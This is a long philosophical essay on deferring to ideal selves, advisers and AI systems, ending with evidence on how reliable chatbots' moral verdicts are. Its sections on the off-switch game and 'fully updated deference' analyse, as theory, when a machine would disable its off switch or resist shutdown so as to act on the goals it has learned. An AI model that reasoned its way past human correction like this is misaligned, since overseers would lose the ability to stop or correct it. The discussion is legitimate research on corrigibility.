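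In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) raises a similar difficulty. David is miserable in a foreign country and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. With full information he would be a fan of music, so his ideal self would want him to go. But Zhuang finds it counterintuitive that going would be good for the actual David if he has no feeling for music.

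That depends on why the ideal David likes music. Sobel describes someone who has no wish to taste pineapple but would love it if she did, and he argues that this benefit wouldn't be alien to her. If David would similarly enjoy the festival once he got there, his ideal self knows something useful about him. If only the ideal David could enjoy it, because he has a trained ear, the actual David would be bored, and a fully informed adviser would tell him to stay in. This reply doesn't work for the person without empathy. Her adviser has acquired a concern for the friends as well as knowledge of their discomfort, and full information about herself won't give the actual person that concern.

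### Taking in every possible life

An adviser who ranks Nora's possible lives has to know what it would be like to live each of them. Rosati also doubts that one person could know this. As Norlin explains, choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't give you different tastes. By contrast, a person who pays sympathetic attention to others develops sensibilities that a resolutely obtuse person stifles, and fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. Someone who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

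Sobel had made a related argument in 1994, with a first kiss as one of his examples. An adviser who has already experienced many kisses can't experience another as if it were her first. The blog post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs his argument using two kinds of adviser. One lives all the lives in sequence and remembers them, so she knows too much to live each new life as Nora would. The other forgets each life before starting the next, and her verdicts from different lives may contradict each other. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limits these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

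Defenders of the idealized self can require less of it. Norlin suggests that full information might mean all that a person is capable of knowing, which Rosati might accept. The post also rejects Sobel's assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. This is a good reply if the idealized self is supposed to be an expert, because an expert only needs to judge better than Nora does. We defer to weather forecasters who haven't experienced every kind of storm. A definition of what is good for Nora, however, would have to give the right answer about every life.

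But Nora can't consult her ideal self or learn V⁺(A) directly. Lonnie would have to find out from someone like a doctor what Lonnie-Plus wants. Doctors, friends and later selves can estimate V⁺(A), and Nora can defer to those she has reason to think estimate it well.

### Why correct desires at all?

Enoch, who defended moral deference, argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that theories like these can't justify preferring ideal desires to actual ones. In his analogy, as Sobel retells it, you replace your watch's battery because you want the watch to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and you would have no such reason to replace the battery. Correcting people's desires likewise makes sense if the desires are supposed to track an independent fact about what is good. But on many of these theories, things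 are good *because* people would desire them under ideal conditions.

This objection matters for deference because Nora defers to an expert for the sake of accuracy. If her ideal self's desires determine what is good for her, they can't be inaccurate, but only because of how the theory defines goodness. Railton's account is less vulnerable, because he thinks facts about a person explain what her ideal self would want.

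Sobel replies that the ideal self tracks facts about what the options are like. In a careful test of which ice cream you like best, the testers clean your palate between flavours and make sure you are equally hungry each time, so that you respond to how each flavour really tastes. They can do this without knowing which flavour you ought to prefer. In the same way, Sobel argues, a desire that depends on a false impression of something isn't fully a desire for that thing as it is. Enoch rejected this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. However, he had already conceded that his argument leaves room for theories that openly revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel says that Lewis and Railton offered their theories in that spirit.

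Sobel's reply justifies giving Nora's ideal self an accurate picture of her options. It doesn't justify making her calmer or kinder than Nora.

### Better information or different motives

If idealization improves only Nora's information, her ideal self is a database expert who uses Nora's own utilities. Weak Desire Reflection then covers the case, at least in the conditional form that survived the lottery example.

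Suppose instead that idealization also makes Nora kinder. Her brother is lonely and likes having her at home, and the kinder Nora values a day at home at 9, while the actual Nora values it at 6. If the actual Nora already knows how lonely he is, the difference doesn't come from anything she has failed to notice, so Weak Desire Reflection gives her no reason to adopt the 9. She may wish she were kinder, but that would be her own desire, and she wouldn't be deferring to anyone's better information.

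In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) lists eight people whose desires seem open to correction, and thinks that only one of them, Alfred, straightforwardly fits this informational model. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but doesn't know that it is a robot without consciousness. Harriet has a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't have it, but she isn't missing any fact. Idealizing Harriet by removing her sadistic desire puts her wish ahead of that desire, and Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should take priority over other desires.

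Even information can be hard to separate from motives. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. If you are an altruist and learn that it would convert you too, the novel looks more like brainwashing, even though after reading it you would say that it had shown you a better way to live. Asking whether the same method could convince people of anything, whatever its content, may not settle which view is right. People become attached to whatever town they grow up in, which doesn't seem suspicious, and the novel may work only because of what it says.

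If Nora's utilities were stored in her brain as a separate list, we could check whether reading the novel had changed them. Carlsmith assumes instead that people's beliefs, habits and values are thoroughly tangled together. If so, there may sometimes be no fact about whether Nora, after being converted by the novel, has the same utilities and knows more, or has new utilities.

### When idealizations end in different places

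Carlsmith also worries that a person might end up with different values depending on the order in which she learned things. Railton had noticed this problem when he suggested that a series of small changes in belief could take us from A to A+, but only if their order makes no difference in the end, which he called a "big 'if'". Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes a failure to converge as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's, which appeal to what *we* would value.

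One could try to identify the right procedure for idealizing people. Carlsmith considers three ways to do this and finds problems with all of them:

- **Choosing without reference to the person's attitudes.** Full information seems the obvious candidate, but it doesn't settle how to resolve conflicts between values. A being who had it might also need a brain the size of a galaxy, and its favourite world might make no sense to the person it came from.
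- **Choosing by her actual attitudes.** These may conflict too, and she could be wrong about which procedure to trust.
- **Choosing by her idealized attitudes.** This is circular, like choosing the best voting system by whatever voting system is best. A procedure that approves of itself isn't thereby trustworthy, since successful brainwashing could make a person approve of the brainwashing.

If there are several endpoints, V⁺(A) no longer stands for a single number, and the rule can't be applied as it stands. The natural replacement is an average:

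V(A) = the sum, over all endpoints i, of wᵢ × Vᵢ(A),

where Vᵢ(A) is how strongly the ideal self at endpoint i would want Nora to do A, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose Nora would reach one endpoint if she read the Stoics before she read Tolstoy, and another if she read them in the opposite order:

| | Relief work | A life in music | Eating bricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoics first | 9 | 5 | 0 |
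| Tolstoy first | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 6 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Weights 0.4 and 0.6 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0 |

Averaging the endpoints' utilities requires a common scale, as does any combination of different people's utilities. If one endpoint is the right one and Nora doesn't know which, the weights are her credences (assuming her choice is no evidence about which is right). If no endpoint is the right one, the weights are each endpoint's share of the decision, like the votes of Pettigrew's selves, and someone has to choose those weights.

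Nora can still learn from her endpoints where they agree. Both rank eating bricks last, so every choice of weights does too, and she doesn't need to compare their scales. This agreement can't be an accident like Omar and Lucy's about the picnic, because fully informed selves wouldn't disagree about the weather. Carlsmith likewise thinks a person would be making a mistake by devoting herself to eating bricks if none of her plausible ideal selves would favour it, even if those selves disagree about much else.

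Carlsmith trusts a modestly improved version of himself more than a vastly improved one. His example of a modest improvement is a ghost who can travel anywhere and has unlimited patience, but can't understand anything that Carlsmith couldn't. A commenter on the essay suggests idealizing in small steps, with each self approving the next. That is more plausible than approving a distant self all at once, but enough small steps could still lead to someone the first self wouldn't trust. Carlsmith concludes that ideal selves are advisers, and that a person can choose how much to defer to them. If he is right, Nora has to judge an ideal self's values by her current ones, as Briggs's agnostic had to judge the university before enrolling.

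Two proposals about AI use the same idea. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "indirect normativity" for the broader strategy of giving an AI a way to work out what is valuable instead of a list of values. Yudkowsky's AI would in effect estimate V⁺(A) for everyone and act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Where they agree, no one has to weigh them against each other, but someone still has to choose the extrapolation procedure, and a different procedure might lead to different agreements. *Against utilitarianism* notes that criticisms of ideal-adviser theories may also apply to this proposal. One commenter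 on that post replies that using ideal selves to choose an ethical theory is different from using them to judge how good a life is, which was the target of Sobel's 1994 argument.

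## When is it rational to let an agent with different values decide for you?

Nora can't hand her decisions to her ideal self, but she can hand them to other people or machines, whose values will rarely match hers exactly. People often do this. Investors, for example, pay advisers fees they would rather not pay, because the advisers know more about markets. Total Trust doesn't specify how much difference in values Nora can accept.

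Herrmann and colleagues study a person who is unsure of an agent's beliefs, utilities and reach, which is the range of decisions and options open to it. They assume that the person and the agent both maximise expected utility. They admit that AI systems built on neural networks rarely do, and offer their results as a benchmark. If it is hard to justify delegating to a rational agent, they think it will be harder with an opaque one.

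### Delegating every decision

Suppose Nora is considering letting an agent make any decision that might come up. Write u_P for the agent's utilities, and m for one particular combination of credences and utilities that it might have. E_m is the agent's own estimate if m is its actual state of mind. Herrmann and colleagues prove that Nora should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if, for every m and any two acts a and b,

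if E_C(u(a) | m) > E_C(u(b) | m), then E_m(u_P(a)) > E_m(u_P(b)).

In words, if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead Nora to prefer a to b, the agent must prefer a to b too. It also follows that if the agent thinks X more likely than Y, Nora must think X at least as likely as Y once she learns the agent's beliefs and values.

The theorem assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and utilities, so it doesn't cover modest experts. It also makes assumptions about the available acts, most importantly that any two can be combined into one that depends on an event, such as "go on the picnic if E is true, and otherwise stay at home".

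An example shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 70% chance of a dry day, and an AI assistant always knows whether the day will be dry. Her utilities are 10 for a dry picnic, 0 for a wet one and 6 for a day at home. She is 90% confident that the assistant shares these utilities and 10% confident that it loves rain, valuing a wet picnic at 10, a dry one at 0 and a day at home at 6. An assistant with her utilities would send her out only on dry days, which gives her an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. A rain-loving one would send her out only on wet days, which gives her 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2. She therefore expects 0.9 × 8.8 + 0.1 × 4.2 = 8.34 from delegating and 7 from deciding alone, so she should let the assistant decide. Delegating remains the better choice as long as her credence that it loves rain is below about 39%.

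But she shouldn't let it make every decision. Consider a choice between these two options:

- Stay at home whatever happens.
- Go on the picnic if the assistant loves rain and knows that the day will be dry, and otherwise stay at home.

Nora prefers the second option, which has a 7% chance of gaining her 4 and is otherwise the same as the first. A rain-loving assistant that knows the day will be dry will choose the first. The two options have the same result in every other case, so delegating this decision leaves her 0.28 worse off on average. The proof constructs a decision like this for any disagreement between Nora and the agent, however unlikely the disagreement is. This works because the agent knows its own beliefs and values, and so ignores what each option would do if they were different.

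Few everyday decisions depend on the decision-maker's state of mind. An important exception is whether to replace the assistant if it turns out to have the wrong values.

The theorem also rules out deferring to the agent's values. Learning about the agent can change Nora's credences, but her utilities stay fixed. If she prefers one outcome to another, and there are acts that would guarantee each, the agent must already rank them as she does.

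### Delegating some decisions

If Nora delegates only a limited range of decisions, she can tolerate more disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a disagreement about facts. Nora's credence in rain is 0.5, and someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent's credence is either 0.6 or 0.4. Nora thinks the agent is so underconfident that a credence of 0.6 would make her certain of rain, and a credence of 0.4 would make her certain of dry weather.

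She should let the agent decide whether to buy the ticket, whatever the price. At 50 cents, the agent will buy only if it is going to rain, so she expects to gain 25 cents by letting it decide and nothing by buying the ticket herself. At prices below 40 cents or above 60 cents, the agent does what she would have done. If she learned that the agent's credence was 0.6, she would be certain of rain and happy to pay 90 cents, but the agent would refuse. This disagreement costs her nothing, because she would also have refused without the agent.

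Three of their other cases involve boxes with unknown sums of money inside. Opening a box gets Nora whatever is in it, and leaving it shut gets her nothing. Her expected payoffs are:

| Adviser | Nora decides alone | The adviser decides | The adviser decides by Nora's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 2.00 | 1.92 | 2.33 |
| Risk-averse, charging no fee | 0 | 22.9 | 29.2 |
| Wider reach | 0.67 | 1.90 | 1.90 |

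In the noisy adviser's case, the box is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. On her own, Nora would open it and expect 2. The adviser first looks into another box, which tells him one amount that isn't in hers. He also gets either a bonus of 4 or a penalty of 3, with equal probability, if her box is opened. With the bonus he always opens it, so she still expects 2. With the penalty he opens it only if he has seen the −5 elsewhere, so she expects 11/6, or about 1.83. The average is 1.92. His information would raise her expectation by 0.33 if he used her utilities, but his using his own lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide alone.

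The sums are larger in the risk-averse adviser's case. The box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Nora would leave it shut because it is worth −$12.50 on average. The adviser again rules out one amount, but he values each sum at the square root of its size, so −$400 counts as −20 and $225 as 15. Letting him decide is worth about $22.90 to Nora.

Nora benefits from the square-root adviser's information despite his utilities. Herrmann and colleagues credit his attitude to risk with protecting her from the loss of $400, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. An adviser with the same information and Nora's utilities would open the box only after seeing the −$400 elsewhere, and would earn her $29.20. The square-root adviser also opens it after seeing the $25, although the other three amounts average −$25.

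They also suppose that this adviser charges $50, and conclude that Nora should still hire him. In plain payoffs she shouldn't. If he charges her every time, she loses about $27 on average, and if he charges only when he opens the box, she loses about $2. Their method scores a decision-maker by the size of his errors minus the size of his successes, and the score they print for this adviser is the one he would get if he worked for nothing. (They also leave out two of the noisy adviser's successes, but correcting this doesn't change their conclusion that Nora should decide alone.)

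*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu 2024) gives a stricter condition. In its model, a person either acts on an algorithm's public prediction or leaves a yes-or-no decision to an agent with private information. It is best for her to delegate if and only if she would have made the same decision had she seen what the agent saw. Nora's case doesn't meet this condition, because she would not have opened the box after seeing the $25. She still gains by delegating, because the adviser could see any of four amounts, and she loses less from their disagreement about one than she gains from the other three.

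### Reach

The last adviser in the table has Nora's beliefs and utilities, and differs from her only in which boxes he can open. She can open three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the third shut, so a box chosen at random is worth (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.67 to her. He can also open two more, worth 2.5 and 5, so the average when he decides is 9.5/5 = 1.90. She would be better off with him even if he charged her 1 for each box.

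Delegating to an adviser with much worse values can still be rational if he has good enough options. If Nora's options are worth at most 3 to her, and every option open to the adviser is worth at least 4 to her, she gains by delegating even if he always picks the one that is worst for her.

Reach can also make a perfectly aligned agent a bad choice. Herrmann and colleagues point out that an AI system may get into situations a person would never face, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. Suppose the adviser with five boxes also faces a sixth situation, in which even the best option is worth −20 to Nora. His average falls to (9.5 − 20)/6 = −1.75. Nora should then decide for herself, even though he shares her values and chooses as well as anyone could.

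These calculations require Nora to have credences about the agent's accuracy, values and reach. When the stakes are low and the decisions repeat, she could get them by delegating some of the time and tracking whether that goes better than deciding herself. Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in which a standard learning algorithm moved towards the better choice. They think this kind of learning is less useful when a single mistake would be serious.

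### Limiting what the agent can do

Nora can also make a suspect agent safer by restricting it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI shares their objective. The AI chooses whom to treat, and a treatment is worth 1 if it helps the patient and −1 if it harms them. The designer can fix the share of patients the AI treats and limit the data it sees.

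Suppose a treatment would help half the patients in a group and harm the other half, with each benefit counted as 1 and each harm as −1. Treating everyone or no one is then worth 0 on average. If an AI has complete data and must treat half the group, an aligned AI will treat only the patients who would benefit, for an average of 0.5, and a misaligned one will treat only those who would be harmed, for −0.5. Now suppose the AI treats only a third of the group, and the data can show that a patient is certain to benefit but can never put the chance of benefit below 1/4. An aligned AI can then achieve an average of 1/3, and a misaligned one can do no worse than −1/6. The possible gain, which was equal to the possible loss, is now twice as large.

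Fudenberg and Liang show that the designer should generally limit the data in only one direction. Where a treatment is unlikely to help, the designer should let the data be as conclusive as possible about who would benefit, but may limit what the data reveal about who would be harmed. A cautious designer should rely on the AI first in groups where about half the patients benefit, since that is where the designer is least sure whether to treat.

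### When a machine should let a person decide

The reverse question is when a machine should let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine whose only goal is to maximise a person's utility, but which doesn't know exactly what her utility is. The machine can act at once and bypass her off switch, switch itself off, or propose the act and let her decide whether to switch it off.

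Suppose the machine has credence 0.6 that an act would be worth 10 to Nora and 0.4 that it would be worth −10, and Nora knows which value is correct.

| The machine's choice | The act is worth 10 | The act is worth −10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let Nora decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The machine should let her decide, because she will stop it only when the act would be bad for her, and the machine aims to avoid such acts. The machine learns from her decision whether the act is good, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare with Good's theorem about free information. If the switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, it would give the machine no such information, and the machine would do better to disable it.

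If Nora makes the wrong decision at a rate of e, letting her decide is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which is better than acting at once if e is below 0.4. In general, if the machine's credence that the act is good is q, and q is at least 0.5, it should let her decide when e is less than 1 − q. She only has to be wrong less often than the machine expects to be. If the machine is 96% confident, it should let her decide only if her error rate is below 4%. If it is certain that the act is good, any chance of a mistake on her part is a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

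They also consider a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the machine's credences about the act's value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of letting her decide over the machine's next best choice is

σ² × E(s) − |μ| × Pr(she overrules the machine).

Here s is how fast the probability that she allows the act rises with its value to her. The first term is large when the machine is very uncertain and her decisions track her interests closely. The second is the machine's expected loss if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and proves that the machine's choice always depends on only five statistics.

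Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as uncertain as possible, however, because a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence supports will ask for permission more often but propose worse acts. The result also depends on whether Nora knows the relevant facts. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), if the machine and the person each see only part of the situation, the machine can have an incentive to disable the switch even when she is perfectly rational. For instance, she might stop a good act because she lacks a fact that the machine has. Elga's cloud-seeder had the same problem with his forecaster.

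In the off-switch game, the machine's goal is whatever Nora's goal is, and the two differ only in what they know about it. The game is therefore not really a case of different values. In Hall's terms, Nora is a database expert about her own utilities.

### After the machine has learned everything

A machine has no reason to consult a database expert once it has the same data. Eliezer Yudkowsky has pressed an objection based on this point, which *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out in detail. Suppose the machine can find out what Nora wants by watching her. It can then disable the switch, learn whether the act is good, and do it only if it is. This is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as letting Nora decide if she never errs, and more if she sometimes does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that other sources of information could create an incentive like this.

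*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* notes that this may be harmless if the machine learns what Nora wants. (In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine infers a person's goals from her behaviour.) The danger is that the machine's way of learning leads it to the wrong goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) uses the example of a machine that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer rushes to switch it off, so it concludes that people don't want them. If it guesses between the other two, or makes half of each, it expects to achieve half of what is possible. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they really want, and it should accept this if it expects the result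 to achieve more than half of what is possible by its own standards. But it can do better by staying on, finding out which of the two remaining things people want and making it. The machine will never consider that people may want neither paperclips nor staples.

If the machine can foresee that it will eventually want to act without interference, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now, even before it has learned everything. This applies the reasoning behind Reflection to the machine's own future opinions.

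Programmers might try to prevent the machine from learning so much, but *Problem of fully updated deference* describes the difficulty with this. The machine has a reason to let people decide only if their behaviour is a good guide to what is valuable, and in that case it can learn what is valuable by watching them.

Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, replied to the objection in the same post. He argued that a machine could become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given the true goal zero probability from the start. He also said that a machine whose final goal differed from people's by 0.1% might still get them 99.9% of what they wanted, which is probably far more than they could get without it. If continuing to observe could do any harm, he said, the machine would ask permission to do so.

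Yudkowsky answered that a machine can stop learning before it is certain, once more evidence isn't worth gathering. It then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He thinks this average will be far from what people value under any learning rule anyone can now write down. People could trust a machine with a perfect rule to act alone, but it still wouldn't let them correct it.

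Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two sides disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nothing could correct. That seems right, and the off-switch game can't settle the disagreement, because it assumes the machine gives some probability to Nora's true utilities and interprets her decisions correctly. Russell's reply makes a harmless outcome more plausible, but it doesn't protect a person if those assumptions fail, which is when she would most need the switch.

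Ryan Carey's reply to the off-switch paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), assumes that the first version of an advanced system will probably contain errors. *New paper*, an announcement by Yudkowsky's research institute, MIRI, summarises the alternative Carey favours, in which a system should follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified part of it works correctly, even if its beliefs about people's goals are badly wrong.

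Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes a machine's deference independent of its uncertainty. It gives the machine five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference to people first and its assigned task last. Such a machine would let Nora switch it off even if it were certain she was making a mistake. It would not be treating her as an expert, because it would obey her whether or not it thought she knew better.

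## Can an AI's evaluations be treated as an expert's credences?

Suppose Nora can spend Saturday at a picnic or visiting her lonely brother. She asks a chatbot, and it answers, "Visiting is better, 80%." If a forecaster had announced an 80% chance of rain, she would know what the number meant and how to check it later. But the chatbot's 80% could mean several things, and each calls for a different response.

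### What the 80% could mean

The chatbot's 80% could be a credence in a claim about value, namely that visiting really is better than the picnic. The credence rule then applies, and Nora should be 80% confident too, provided she has reason to think that the chatbot judges such questions better than she does and that the number reflects how confident it is. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a model's stated confidence may be learned rhetoric, and users may put too much trust in a precise figure even when a model is well calibrated on average. The paper's tests cover factual questions, not subjective advice.

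The chatbot's number could also be a forecast of human judgement, namely that 80% of people would choose the visit. This is a claim about facts, so the ordinary expert rule covers it, and a survey could test it. If Nora trusts the forecast, she should be 80% confident that a person picked at random would choose the visit, and practically certain that most people would. Neither number is a credence that visiting is better. To get that credence, she needs a view about how well popular opinion tracks what is better. If she starts at 50%, and thinks that 60% of better options and 30% of worse ones get majorities this large, her credence should rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.15), or two thirds.

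A model's own verdicts are not necessarily good forecasts of this kind. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares models' probabilities with the proportions of people who chose each option. The highest agreement was 0.65, for the older model GPT-4o mini, and models that agreed more with people were not always better calibrated. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into groups such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Most models gave more weight than a representative sample of US adults to the concerns that liberals emphasise, and more capable models deviated further from the sample. A model with unusual verdicts might still predict other people's verdicts well, but someone would have to ask it for predictions and check them.

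Finally, the number could just express preferences that the system acquired in training. It might reflect how often the system picks the visit when asked repeatedly, or the kind of answer that people rewarded. The desirability rule would then have Nora copy the system's preference, which makes sense only if training gave it preferences worth copying. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examines 13 models and finds that they overwhelmingly used the language of the most advanced stages of moral development, whatever their size. Some models gave justifications that did not match their choices. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without developing it, but it infers this from correlations.

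Developers can try to influence which reading is right. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) quotes Anthropic's published guidance for its model Claude, which treats ethics as an open inquiry and sets out three possibilities in order. If there is a true ethics that binds all rational agents, Anthropic hopes Claude will follow it. If there isn't, but humanity's moral traditions would converge as they developed, Claude should be good by the standards they would converge on. If neither holds, Claude should follow the ideals in the guidance, as people committed to them would refine them. Claude's evaluations would ideally be credences about value in the first case, forecasts of an idealized human consensus in the second, and expressions of trained ideals in the third. The guidance describes an aim, so Nora can't use it to determine which of these an actual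 answer is.

### From a credence to a desire

Suppose Nora settles on the first reading and trusts the chatbot enough to adopt its 80% credence that visiting is better. As with her friend's credences about the walk and the picnic, she can't infer from this how much to want the visit, and in this case she can't even infer whether to go. Suppose visiting would be better by 1 if it is better, but worse by 5 if it is worse, because her brother would be upset all evening. The expected difference is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so she should go on the picnic, although she is 80% confident that visiting is better.

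Lewis's proof rules out any general rule that sets her desire equal to such a credence. Under Broome's thesis about expected goodness, she should instead ask the chatbot how good it expects things to be if she visits, and how good if she doesn't. As with her friend's estimates, the chatbot must allow for degrees of goodness, use her scale, and estimate something she cares about and doesn't already know. She could check the scale by asking it to rate things whose worth she knows, such as a dry picnic. Whether to believe its estimates is a separate problem.

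### Trust without a track record

We can't check "visiting is better, 80%" against later events the way we check a weather forecast, because nothing that happens will settle to everyone's satisfaction whether visiting was better. Even if Nora visits and is glad she went, her gladness could be weak evidence of that, as gladness was in the case of adopting a child.

The chatbot doesn't need a track record, because Total Trust depends on how accurate Nora expects it to be. Without one, though, she needs some other reason for that expectation, and researchers have looked at several possible reasons.

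One requirement is consistency. If a system's verdict changes when only the wording does, the 80% it reports can't be a stable credence. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested models by asking three related questions about each scenario, to be answered from a single ethical school such as utilitarianism. The answers were translated into logical statements and compared in pairs. In the worst case, 78% of the comparisons were contradictory. The study covered only three small open models, and its questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the changes in verdict may have been reasonable.

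*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports a much larger test of older but more widely known models. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model rewrote each post, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two others then gave verdicts. Trivial changes, such as a different location, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is about what chance would produce, since the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of posts when asked again. Changing the narrator's point of view flipped 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. Changing the instructions or the order of verdict and explanation had an even larger effect, with answers matching only 67.6% of the time.

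Newer models did better on a smaller test. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten scenarios in two wordings each. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true rates of consistency could be considerably lower, and rewording a scenario is a milder test than changing who tells the story.

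Passing such tests would not show that the verdicts are right, since a broken thermometer that always reads 20 degrees is perfectly consistent. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found this in practice. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and trained a small Google model to argue about them. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and then judged them against one another, and training rewarded the answers that won. They compared the model before and after on separate tests:

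| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places, in ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive without getting better at judging. Consistency will also become weaker evidence of anything else if developers start training for it.

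Agreement between models is another candidate. Madur's five models agreed on 79 of 100 scenarios. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.78 overall but 0.08 on the other 21 scenarios. Some of that drop is guaranteed, because those are the scenarios where at least one model dissented. But most of them were questions that moral philosophers also dispute, so the models agreed least where Nora would most want a second opinion. Models that learned from similar texts could also share mistakes.

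Agreement with philosophers is harder to dismiss. For each moral dilemma in MoReBench, professional philosophers listed the points that a good analysis should cover. Models' free-form analyses covered roughly 60% to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison unfair because the philosophers had written checklists and the models had written essays. When they asked models to write checklists too, those of three leading models captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

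This is good evidence that models know which considerations matter, but weaker evidence that they weigh them well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, captured 86% of the points, more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its free-form analyses scored far lower. Writing a good checklist therefore doesn't seem to separate good judges from poor ones. Tests that supply tidy descriptions have a similar weakness. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) reports that models generally beat non-expert humans on standard cases, but argues that such cases may overstate the models' ability by pointing out the morally relevant features in advance.

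Researchers have also proposed testing whether a system reaches its verdicts for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adopts Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues worry about a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a *Nature* paper by May and researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere argues that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence of reliable moral performance at scale. That seems right, since a good reason, unlike a memorised answer, carries over to new cases. But someone still has to decide which reasons are appropriate, and people disagree about that too.

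### Which advisers people choose

People's willingness to trust a system is a poor guide to whether they should. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants received advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and it shifted their judgements whether or not it came with an argument.

People do distinguish between advisers, however. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then showed each person three chatbots' advice on eight everyday dilemmas. The first chatbot recommended the option that the person's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person cared less about. The third argued from the person's own values for the opposite option. Participants chose the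 third chatbot as the one to ask in 40% of choices, compared with about 30% for the second and 32% for the first.

This is a sensible preference if people want to learn something. An adviser who shares Nora's values but disagrees with her may have noticed something she missed, while one who also shares her conclusion mostly reassures her. When people imagined using a chatbot for a new task, their choices shifted towards the one that matched both their values and their decision. They also became warier, picking none of the chatbots in 38% of choices when the chatbot would act for them, up from 12% when they were choosing whom to consult. Park and colleagues asked about hypothetical tasks and did not measure whether any of the advice was good.

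### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) proposes a principle for deciding when to defer to AI. He starts from systems that outperform human experts, for example at detecting disease in medical images. On the view he calls AI Preemptionism, a user should replace her own reasons with the output of such a system. The argument rests on the system's track record, because if it is more reliable than she is, mixing in her own judgement will tend to make her less accurate.

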